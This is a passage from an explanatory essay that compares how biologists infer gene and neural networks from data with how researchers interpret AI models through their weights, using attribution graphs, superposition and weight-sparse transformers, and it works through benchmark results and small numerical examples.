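The second structure is an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the input I raises C directly and also raises B, which represses C. Suppose B settles at the same level as I, and the cell makes C at a rate of I/B. If the input doubles from 1 to 2, the production rate of C jumps from 1 to 2, then falls back to 1 as B doubles. Whether the circuit adapts like this depends on the form of the repression. If the production rate is I/(1 + B) instead, it starts at one-half and settles at two-thirds, so C ends up a third higher even though the wiring and signs are the same.

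Later work generalized this finding. *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size* (Araujo and Liotta, 2018) showed that every network with robust, exact adaptation, whatever its size, can be broken down into modules of two classes. *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* (Araujo and Liotta, 2023) extended the requirements to all networks of chemical reactions and found that networks that can adapt use a form of integral control. *Bayesian model discovery for reverse-engineering biochemical networks from data* (2026) searched for adapting circuits with a different method, which favours simple ones. The search found 31 of Ma and colleagues' 395 wirings, and all 31 belonged to the same two classes.

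The exact requirements depend on what the arrows represent. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* (2017) found the same two classes in gene networks, but the feedback class also needed B to activate its own gene. The reason is that growing cells constantly dilute B. If dB/dt = kC − αB, the circuit settles at C = αB/k, which changes whenever B does. If B also boosts its own production in proportion to its concentration, the equation becomes

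dB/dt = B(kC − α)

and, as long as some B is present, the circuit can settle only at C = α/k. In circuits of enzymes that switch one another on and off, this extra connection is optional, because another enzyme can inactivate B. A biologist who applied the rule for enzymes to a gene network would therefore accept some wirings that cannot adapt.

### Which inferences hold

The adaptation results are mainly useful for inferring structure from function. A biologist who finds that exact adaptation persists when conditions change has good reason to look for one of the two structures. If a complete wiring map contains neither structure, the network cannot adapt robustly, but finding one shows only that adaptation is possible. An incomplete map cannot safely rule adaptation out, because a missing connection might provide the feedback.

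Identifying a feed-forward loop gives a biologist a short list of behaviours to test for. If X activates Y and both activate Z, Z may need both X and Y (AND logic) or only one of them (OR logic). Switching X's signal on and later off can reveal which, provided that Y starts low and has time to build up. A delay in Z's response only when the signal comes on suggests AND, while a delay only when it goes off suggests OR. The biologist can then test whether the loop causes the delay. If the logic is OR, removing Y's binding site near Z should eliminate the delay. If it is AND, removing the site should stop Z from switching on at all, so the biologist would have to supply Y in advance and check that Z then responds at once.

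## Can a gene network be recovered from gene-activity data?

A biologist who wants to find feed-forward loops in a new organism first needs a map of its gene network. Microscopes can't show which genes regulate which, and testing the connections one at a time is slow. A faster approach is to measure the activity of thousands of genes under many conditions and infer the connections from how the genes change together. Biologists have developed dozens of methods for this inference. The best ones recover some of the network in *E. coli* but do hardly better than guessing in yeast.

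Gene-activity data are usually measurements of RNA. A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into RNA and translating the RNA, so the amount of RNA shows roughly how active the gene is. It does not show how much of the protein the cell has or whether the protein is working, and this causes much of the difficulty in recovering the network.

### Why correlated genes need not be connected

Suppose that gene X activates genes Y and Z, and that Y and Z do not affect each other. If each gene's level has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the network could be

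Y = 0.8X + 0.6e₁

Z = 0.8X + 0.6e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are unrelated random influences. Y and Z each have a correlation of 0.8 with X, which gives them a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. If Y also makes a transcription factor, it would be easy to conclude that Y regulates Z.

One can avoid this mistake by comparing only samples in which X has the same level, which statisticians call conditioning on X. The correlation that remains is

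r(Y,Z | X) = [r(Y,Z) − r(X,Y) r(X,Z)] / √[(1 − r(X,Y)²)(1 − r(X,Z)²)]

Here the top line is 0.64 − 0.64, so the false connection disappears. But if the data don't include the common cause X, which could be an unmeasured protein or a change in temperature, the correlation of 0.64 stays.

Measuring X's RNA may not be enough either. Crp, for example, does little without cAMP, however much Crp RNA the cell contains. If X's RNA level has a correlation of 0.7 with its protein's activity, conditioning on the RNA lowers the correlation between Y and Z only from 0.64 to 0.48.

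Even when the connections between genes are known, their directions may not be. In the chain X → Y → Z, all three genes are correlated, and conditioning on Y removes the correlation between X and Z. The same is true of the reverse chain, Z → Y → X, and of a network in which Y regulates both X and Z. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these three networks without further assumptions, such as a particular form for the random influences. A perturbation can distinguish them, and the table shows what happens in each network when a biologist reduces the activity of Y.

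| Network | Effect on X | Effect on Z |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | None | Changes |
| Z → Y → X | Changes | None |
| X ← Y → Z | Changes | Changes |

Which networks an experiment can tell apart depends on which gene it reduces. Reducing X would identify the first network, because Y and Z would both change there, but it could not separate the other two, where neither would change. An effect also does not prove a direct connection, since reducing X in the first network changes Z through Y.

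### From correlation to regression trees

*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach, Costello and colleagues, 2012) compared 35 inference methods from several families. The simplest ranks every pair of a transcription factor and a possible target by the correlation between their activity levels. This misses some nonlinear relationships. For example, if a gene is active only at medium levels of its regulator, and low, medium and high levels are equally common and equally spaced, the correlation is zero.

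Mutual information catches such cases. It measures how much knowing one gene's level reduces uncertainty about the other's:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all combinations of levels, and p is how often each occurs. For the gene that responds only to medium levels, the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which equals the total uncertainty about whether the gene is on.

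Mutual information does not distinguish direct from indirect connections any better than correlation does. A method called ARACNE tries to remove the indirect ones, using the fact that two genes connected only through a third cannot share more information with each other than either shares with the third. It examines each triangle of connected genes and removes the weakest side. In the example with X, Y and Z (and bell-shaped random influences), X shares 0.74 bits with each target and the targets share 0.38 bits, so ARACNE correctly removes the connection between Y and Z. With the noisy RNA measurement of X, however, X shares only 0.27 bits with each target, less than the targets share with each other, so ARACNE may remove a real connection and keep the false one. ARACNE can also remove a real connection from a feed-forward loop, where all three connections are real.

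Regression methods consider all the regulators of a gene together. GENIE3, one of the best known, builds many regression trees for each target gene, which predict the gene's level from the levels of the transcription factors. At each branch, a tree splits the samples according to whether some factor is above a threshold, choosing the split that most reduces the target's variance within the groups. Suppose the target's levels in four samples are 1, 1, 5 and 5, a variance of 4. If factor A is low in the first two samples and high in the others, splitting on A leaves no variance, so A scores 4. If factor B is high only in the last sample, splitting on B leaves an average variance of 2.7, weighted by group size, so B scores 1.3. GENIE3 combines these scores over all its trees and ranks A above B as a likely regulator.

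Trees can represent combinations, such as a gene that needs two activators at once. They also filter out some indirect connections, because once a tree has split on X, splitting on Y adds little to its prediction of Z. This depends on measuring X well.

Different families of methods make different mistakes. Marbach and colleagues found that correlation and mutual information were best at recovering feed-forward loops, while methods that select a few regulators by regression were better at chains. The regression methods select regulators that each add information the others don't. In a feed-forward loop, X and Y both control a target and X also controls Y, so X and Y carry much of the same information and the method may drop one.

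### Methods that use perturbations

Causal methods search for a whole network of arrows that explains the data. One of them, GES, adds and removes arrows as long as this improves the network's score. GIES does the same but also uses the results of perturbations, which can distinguish between otherwise equivalent graphs. DCDI replaces the step-by-step search with the kind of gradual adjustment used to train neural networks.

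These methods rely on strong assumptions. Most cannot represent feedback loops, which are common in gene networks, as *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) points out. Many also assume that the data include every common cause.

### A blind test on bacteria and yeast

Marbach and colleagues' comparison was part of DREAM5, a public challenge with 29 teams. The organisers added six standard methods. The teams received about 800 measurements from *E. coli*, about 540 from yeast and about 800 from a simulated network modelled on that of *E. coli*. The organisers disguised the genes' names so that nobody could look up the answers. Each team returned a ranked list of predicted connections, which the organisers compared with those known from experiments or from the simulation.

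One of their scores was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of predicted connections that are in the reference network, and recall is the share of the reference network that the method has found. The AUPR summarises precision as one moves down the list and recall rises. A perfect list scores 1, and a random list scores about the share of candidate pairs that are really connected, which was roughly 0.01 in the simulated network. *KBoost*, which introduces a newer method, gives these scores on the same data:

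| Method | Simulated network | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| GRNBoost2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| ENNET | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| KBoost | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

GENIE3 won the challenge, but its score fell by more than two-thirds between the simulation and the real bacterium. The two methods that did best on the simulation were the two worst on *E. coli*, so success on simulated data is a poor guide to which method to use. By another measure, GENIE3 did barely better than guessing in yeast. Given a real connection and an unconnected pair, both chosen at random, it ranked the real one higher 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, compared with 62 per cent in *E. coli* and 82 per cent in the simulation.

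A likely reason, Marbach and colleagues found, is that the RNA levels of transcription factors and their targets tend to be correlated in *E. coli* but not in yeast, probably because yeast cells do more to control proteins after making the RNA. Without that correlation, these methods have little to detect. The yeast data also contained far fewer measurements from cells in which someone had altered a particular transcription factor. Marbach and colleagues counted three, compared with 67 for *E. coli*. Methods that explicitly used such measurements were better at finding the altered factors' targets.

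No single method was best on all three networks, but combining methods worked well. The organisers averaged each connection's rank over all the teams' lists. The combined list came first on the simulated network, third on *E. coli* and sixth on yeast, out of 35, and had by far the best overall score. Combining as few as three methods could clearly improve the results if they came from different families. *EnsInfer* later reported that its combination of methods also outperformed any single one. Averaging removes mistakes that only some methods make, but not those that all of them share, such as a connection suggested by a hidden common cause. The combined list still recovered the yeast network poorly.

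### Single cells

The measurements in DREAM5 averaged over many cells. Newer techniques measure RNA in thousands of individual cells. This gives much more data, but the data are noisier because the techniques miss much of the RNA in each cell. BEELINE, a benchmark from 2020, tested 12 methods on such data. *Machine learning methods for gene regulatory network inference* explains that the data came from small synthetic networks, published models of how particular cells develop, and real human and mouse cells.

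The three methods that did best on the synthetic networks were close to guessing on the published models. Many of the false connections they predicted there joined genes that were two steps apart, as one would expect if the methods report indirect regulation as direct. For real cells, BEELINE compared each method's most confident predictions with a map of where transcription factors bind in the same type of cell. Most methods did about as well as guessing, and none had more than 1.5 times the precision of a random list.

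### Scoring against an incomplete map

Some of these scores may be too low, because nobody has a complete map to compare the predictions with. If a method proposes 100 connections, 60 of them real, but the reference network contains only half of all real connections, the method's measured precision will be about 30 per cent instead of 60.

The connections missing from a reference would not affect the ranking of methods if they were a random sample, but references cover well-studied genes better than others. Suppose a reference contains 80 per cent of the real connections of well-studied genes and 20 per cent of the rest, and two methods each propose 100 connections. Method A finds 50 real connections among the well-studied genes and 10 elsewhere, of which 42 are in the reference. Method B finds 20 among the well-studied genes and 50 elsewhere, of which 26 are in the reference. Method A seems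 much better, although it found 60 real connections and method B found 70.

Marbach and colleagues reduced the problem by ignoring genes with no known connections. They also tested 53 of the combined list's new predictions for *E. coli* in the laboratory. They used a chemical to activate each transcription factor and checked whether the predicted target responded in normal bacteria but not in bacteria without the factor. The experiments supported 23 of the 53 predictions. Scoring against the reference alone would have counted those 23 as errors.

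The results depended heavily on the factor. Ten of 12 predictions held up for PurR, which helps control production of some of DNA's building blocks, but none did for RhaR, which responds to the sugar rhamnose. No measurement in the data came from bacteria given rhamnose, so RhaR had probably been inactive throughout, and a method cannot learn what a factor does from data in which that factor is inactive. However, four of seven predictions for the copper sensor CueR held up even though no measurements tested copper.

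A method's score also depends on the kind of reference it is compared with. *PSGRN* describes the three that BEELINE uses for real cells: binding sites in the same or a closely related cell type, binding sites and other evidence pooled from many sources, and a database of functional interactions that need not involve transcription. A factor can bind near a gene without regulating it, so the first kind contains some connections that have no effect. The third includes indirect interactions, so methods get credit for predicting them. The methods BEELINE tested generally scored higher against the third kind than against the second, which suggests that many of their predictions were indirect.

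### Scoring against perturbations

Chevalley and colleagues relied mainly on a different kind of test, based on two screens in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene per cell and then measured RNA from the other genes. After quality checks, each screen had about 163,000 cells. One covered 622 perturbed genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the other covered 383 in RPE1, a retinal cell line. The team withheld a fifth of the cells for scoring.

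If a method predicts an arrow from A to B, reducing A should change B. The first score is the average shift in B's levels over all the predicted arrows. The second, the false omission rate, is the share of pairs with no predicted path from A to B in which B changed significantly anyway. If B changed in 150 of 1,000 such pairs, the rate is 15 per cent, and about 5 percentage points of that would be false alarms from the statistical test. Both scores can be calculated without a reference network, but they can't distinguish direct connections from indirect ones.

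In the real screens, the methods that used perturbations did no better overall than methods that ignored them, though they should have had a large advantage and usually do on simulated data. GIES ranked below GES, its counterpart without perturbations, in both screens. GRNBoost, a relative of GENIE3, came first in one screen and second in the other. The best method that used perturbations, a version of DCDI, came second in one screen and third in the other. The arrows it predicted had strong effects, but it missed many others.

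These results are evidence against the algorithms more than against perturbations. Several methods could not handle all the genes at once, so the team divided the genes into groups and ran the method on each group. If X is in one group and Y and Z are in another, X becomes a hidden common cause of Y and Z even though it was measured. This grouping is only part of the explanation, because another version of DCDI could handle all the genes and still ranked tenth of 12 in both screens. A public competition based on the benchmark has since produced better methods. According to *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (2026), methods designed for such data outperformed those derived from causal theory.

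### Predicting perturbations that nobody has tried

Once biologists have perturbed a gene, they can read the effects directly from the data. A network model would be more useful if it could predict the effects of perturbations no one has tried, and it might do this even if some of its arrows were wrong.

*Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023) compared a neural network, GEARS, with a baseline that infers a gene network from data and passes the effect of a perturbation along its connections. GEARS, which also uses existing knowledge about which genes have related roles, predicted the effects of unseen perturbations better. Other groups trained foundation models, large neural networks that learn from the RNA of millions of cells and that researchers then adapt to particular tasks. The developers of two such models, scGPT and scFoundation, also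 reported that their models could predict the effects of perturbations.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, GEARS and another neural network called CPA. The first test used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the other half. The main baseline simply adds the two separate effects:

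predicted level = level with A alone + level with B alone − normal level

If a third gene's level (on a logarithmic scale) is normally 5, rises to 6 when gene A is raised, and rises to 7 when gene B is raised, the baseline adds the two increases and predicts 8 when both are raised. Every neural network had a substantially larger error than this baseline.

The sum cannot predict interactions, in which the combined effect differs from the two separate effects added together. A model of the network should be able to explain interactions, but only about 4 per cent of the measured effects were clear interactions, so they hardly affect the average error. The team therefore tested them separately, comparing the neural networks with a baseline that always predicts no change. This baseline can find some interactions by accident. In the example it predicts 5 where the sum predicts 8, which amounts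 to predicting that the two effects partly cancel, and most real interactions are of this kind. None of the neural networks found interactions better than this baseline did.

The second test was to predict the effect of changing a gene that the model had never seen perturbed. One baseline predicted the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. Another was a linear model:

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

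Y contains each gene's level after each perturbation, and b is each gene's average. G and P describe each gene and each perturbation with a short list of numbers, and the fitted matrix W determines how the two combine. None of the neural networks consistently beat either baseline. The most accurate method was the linear model with perturbation descriptions learned from a screen of a different cell line. Gene descriptions that the foundation models had learned from millions of mostly unperturbed cells helped little. This is consistent with the problem of equivalent graphs, since many causal explanations that a perturbation would rule out still fit data from unperturbed cells.

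Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some earlier comparisons were too easy. For example, the linear model in scGPT's original evaluation seems to have predicted no change for every unseen perturbation. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' own benchmark covered only four data sets, but others reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple baseline outperformed the best neural networks. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten data sets.

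An average can score well because many perturbations affect cells in similar ways. Suppose every perturbation lowers a gene's level by 2, perhaps because the procedure stresses the cells, and then raises or lowers it by a further 0.5 depending on the perturbation. Always predicting a fall of 2 gives 94 per cent less squared error than predicting no change, but it doesn't distinguish one perturbation from another. A neural network that captured some of those differences could easily score worse than the average if it made small errors elsewhere.

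Defenders of the neural networks make the related argument that the usual scores don't capture what the models do well. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites several newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use. That is sensible, but a good score is weak evidence for a model if the measure was chosen because the model does well on it.

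Simple baselines have become part of the standard test. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* (2025) adopted Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model for comparison. For the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a familiar stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reports that a method without a neural network was at least as good as several deep models on four data sets. So far, the advantage of neural networks depends on how one measures it. A lower average error alone would not show that a model had recovered the gene network, because adding the separate effects of two genetic perturbations predicts their combined effect well without any information about which genes regulate which.

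### Inferring neural wiring from activity

Neuroscientists face the same difficulties when they try to infer the connections between neurons from recordings of their activity. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed in 2020 that even unlimited recordings of every neuron may not be enough to recover those connections. In strongly connected networks, inference methods tended to report connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated. This happened when the equations behind a method did not match the network's real behaviour, and they never match it exactly.

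Stimulation helps here too. If two neurons always have the same activity, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 onto a third neuron predict the same result as weights of 1 and 0, so we can tell which is right only by making the two neurons differ. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, studied this in simulated networks of 8 to 30 neurons, estimating the weights from how each neuron's activity related to every neuron's activity one step earlier. Guessing gave an error of about 0.54. With 12 neurons, all of them recorded, the error was above 4 without stimulation and about 0.03 with moderate random stimulation. Very strong stimulation made the estimates worse again because it outweighed the network's own activity.

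In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026), Kinger, Bertram and colleagues applied a more flexible method to real recordings of the worm. They trained a neural network on short stretches of activity from 80 types of neuron and used it to estimate how strongly each neuron's activity influenced every other neuron's a quarter of a second later. In a simulated network, the method ranked a real connection above an unconnected pair 83 per cent of the time. In the worm, it did so 58 per cent of the time when judged against the connectome, about the same as plain correlation. When judged against the functional connections that Randi and colleagues had measured by stimulating neurons, it did so 64 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for correlation.

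Kinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method reproduces neither network as a whole. Their recordings cover only part of the nervous system, so unrecorded neurons can be hidden common causes, and four images a second is too slow to separate the steps of a fast signal. The method was more informative about timing. Its estimates matched the connectome best at short delays and the map of possible serotonin signals at much longer ones, although it had no information about which neurons use which transmitter.

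## Which obstacles remain when every weight of an AI model is known?

An AI model's developers have every weight in a file, so nobody has to infer the model's connections from its activity, as Kinger and colleagues tried to do for the worm. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes mechanistic interpretability as a sort of connectomics for artificial systems.

In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed six advantages that researchers studying artificial neural networks have over neuroscientists. They can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, and they have the weights as well as the connectome. Starting from random noise, they can generate an input that strongly activates a chosen unit, which helps show what the unit detects. They can also edit any unit or weight, and they can all study the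 same model. Many networks also reuse the same weights in many places, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex.

These advantages remove most of the obstacles that biologists face, though not all of them.

| Obstacle in biology | Situation in an AI model |
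|---|---|
| Connectomes lack signs and strengths | Every weight is a known number |
| Neuropeptides bypass the wiring | No signal bypasses the connections |
| Thresholds and response curves are mostly unknown | The model's code and parameters specify them |
| Biologists can record only some neurons | Researchers can record every unit |
| Wiring and activity data come from different animals | Every copy of a model is identical |
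| Perturbations are slow and may harm the animal | Researchers can change any unit and undo the change |
| Neuromodulators alter the effect of a connection | Weights stay fixed after training, but attention alters their effect |
| Several mechanisms can explain the same data | Several explanations may still fit one model |

A language model also takes the text it has already produced as input, so a long computation can run partly through that text, outside the network, just as the stretch reflex runs partly through the leg.

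A complete record of a model's weights does not explain what the model does. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program. A computer can run such a program from the compiled file alone, but a person who has only that file still has to work out what the program does.

### More features than units

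Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The transformer's layers read from this list and add their results to it. Attention layers move information between token positions, while layers of neurons called MLPs process each position separately.

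A neuron in an AI model often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that stands for something recognisable, such as the past tense.

Suppose a model has only two units but must represent five features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane whose coordinates are the two units' activities, with the directions 72 degrees apart. To measure a feature, a later unit multiplies each activity by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, with a strength of 1, the reading is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A threshold of 0.5 therefore picks out the right feature. But if the first feature points along the first unit's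 axis, that unit responds positively to three of the five features, so its activity alone doesn't reveal which one is present.

This works only when few features are present at once. If only the first feature's two neighbours are present, each reads just 0.19, while the first feature reads 0.62. The model would then miss both neighbours and wrongly detect the first feature.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, measured how much a neuron can mix. They trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which only the eight most active could pass on a signal. To test how easy these neurons were to understand, they had another language model describe what activated each of 100 neurons and use the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new passages. The predictions were right 87 per cent of the time,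 compared with 61 per cent for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well, and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers then trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate a sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons.

Neurons may still be useful units of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from learned features. But an explanation with few neurons can still be hard to understand if each neuron responds to several things.

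### Connections that change with the input

Attention creates a different problem. At each position, an attention layer gives every earlier position (and the current one) a score, which depends on the tokens at both. It then converts the scores s into shares:

share of position j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first supplies 79 per cent of the information that the layer moves, and the others supply 11 per cent each. In another sentence, the same weights might produce scores of 0, 2 and 0, and the first position would then supply only 11 per cent, about a seventh as much as before.

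Attention changes the strength of the connections between positions with each input, much as neuromodulators change conna strengths in the circuit that produces the crab's stomach rhythm, although researchers can calculate attention exactly. A wiring map therefore can't describe the connection between two positions with a single number. It would have to include the rule that sets the connection's strength for each input.

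### Tracing one answer through a model

One way around this is to explain a single prediction at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method that produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that contributed to one token of a model's answer. They applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

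Researchers first train a more readable substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while using few features at once. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs was still 22 per cent.

When the substitute simply takes the place of the MLPs, such errors build up from layer to layer. In the small model, the most likely next token stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. (The team had left out the easiest ones.) For the prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore add back whatever the substitute gets wrong, as separate error nodes. They also hold attention fixed at the values it had on that prompt. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the original, and the effect of one feature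 on another is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

If a feature has an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 onto another, it contributes 0.6 to the other's input. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace the model's answer back step by step to the words of the prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20 per cent. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The result is a proposed circuit, a set of features and connections said to carry out the task.

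Finally, they test the circuit by changing features in the original model. The graph for Haiku adding 36 and 59 has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team reversed the activity of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as it would for 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph evidently separated the pathways correctly but did not capture everything that happens in them.

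More systematic tests gave similar results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of switching features off. The substitute also predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over further layers.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph covers. In one example from the small model, features rather than error nodes supplied 80 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61 per cent of the influence on the answer back to the prompt. The second figure is lower because a path cannot be traced through even a single error node. If features supply 80 per cent of the input at each of two steps, only 64 per cent of the influence passes through features at both.

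Some graphs are much less complete. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software by garbling the words, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the team could not tell what led to the refusal. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature may be inactive because another one suppressed it, and that suppression may determine the model's answer.

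Holding attention fixed can hide the most interesting step. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but not to anything that explains how the model identified that option as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention. Attention is harder to summarise because it depends on pairs of features, one at each of two positions. If each position has 235 active features, there are more than 55,000 pairs.

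An attribution graph describes a model's activity on one input, so it is not a wiring map. It is like a record of which connections in a worm's brain carried a signal as the worm made a single turn. Another prompt gives another graph, and a mechanism that is inactive on all the chosen prompts will not appear in any of the graphs.

### Reading the weights themselves

To get something closer to a wiring map, researchers can calculate a virtual weight between two features, which does not depend on the prompt. It measures how far the direction in which one feature writes to the residual stream matches the direction that another reads:

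V = Σₖ dₖ eₖ

Here d is the list of numbers that the first feature adds to the residual stream, and e is the list of weights the second feature uses to read from it. Because all features share the same stream, almost every feature has some virtual weight onto every later one.

Many of these connections are side effects of superposition. In the example with five features, a later unit that reads the first feature has a virtual weight of 1 from that feature, 0.31 from two others, and −0.81 from the remaining two. If the unit needs only the first feature, the other four weights are interference, but a researcher can't tell that from the weights alone.

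Ameisen and colleagues studied a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The connections made more sense once they gave more importance to pairs of features that are often active together. But this correction can hide inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time. It also brings back some of the difficulty of inferring gene networks from correlations, which knowing every weight had seemed to avoid.

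Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. It does little harm because other connections usually outweigh it.

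Strong connections matter most in the fly's visual system, but in this model a weight's size was an unreliable guide to its importance, since useful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Turner and colleagues instead ranked the weights by their effect on the model's output. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect lowered the probability the model typically gave the correct next token by only about 1 per cent. Removing 85 per cent lowered it by about 7 per cent. Even then, nearly 50 million virtual weights remain, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

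Turner and colleagues suspect that they divided the model into the wrong parts. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a layer multiplies two inputs by these four weights:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 |

In a table of weights with rows of 3, 1 and 1, 3, every input affects every output. The table is the sum of two simpler ones, one in which every entry is 2 and one with rows of 1, −1 and −1, 1. The first responds only to the sum of the inputs and the second only to their difference. When both inputs are 1, the first gives the correct outputs of 4 and 4, and the second adds nothing. Each part has a clear role, although every weight in the original table combines both.

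In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such parts in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The parts must add up to the original weights, and only a few should be necessary for any given input. It must be possible to remove any combination of the others without much changing the model's output, even if a program picks the combination to do as much damage as possible. The team understood some of the parts well enough to edit them by hand and change the model's predictions about emotions in the way they expected. This is encouraging, but the model is tiny by current standards.

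### Training models with few connections

Another approach is to train a model to have few connections, as the fly's brain does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

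The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the team searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else held at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

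Another circuit determines whether the model closes one square bracket or two. It averages the signal from a detector of opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model closes only one. The team predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did, both in the full sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure is better evidence of understanding than reproducing the model's successes.

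But the team already knew which tasks to look for. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The researchers are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without knowing the task, but they think this would be difficult for the bracket circuit, whose main parts have 283 connections. Biologists who infer function from the fly's wiring also depend on already knowing some functions.

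Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the computing demands and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

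A small circuit can also be misleading. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result, then ran the same kind of search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes. In another circuit, a node responded to female names, although it responded to male ones in the full model. Removing the right combination of nodes had made the remaining ones do something new. Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their average, which may have made this easier. Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and the worst-case removals that Bushnaq and colleagues use might catch such circuits.

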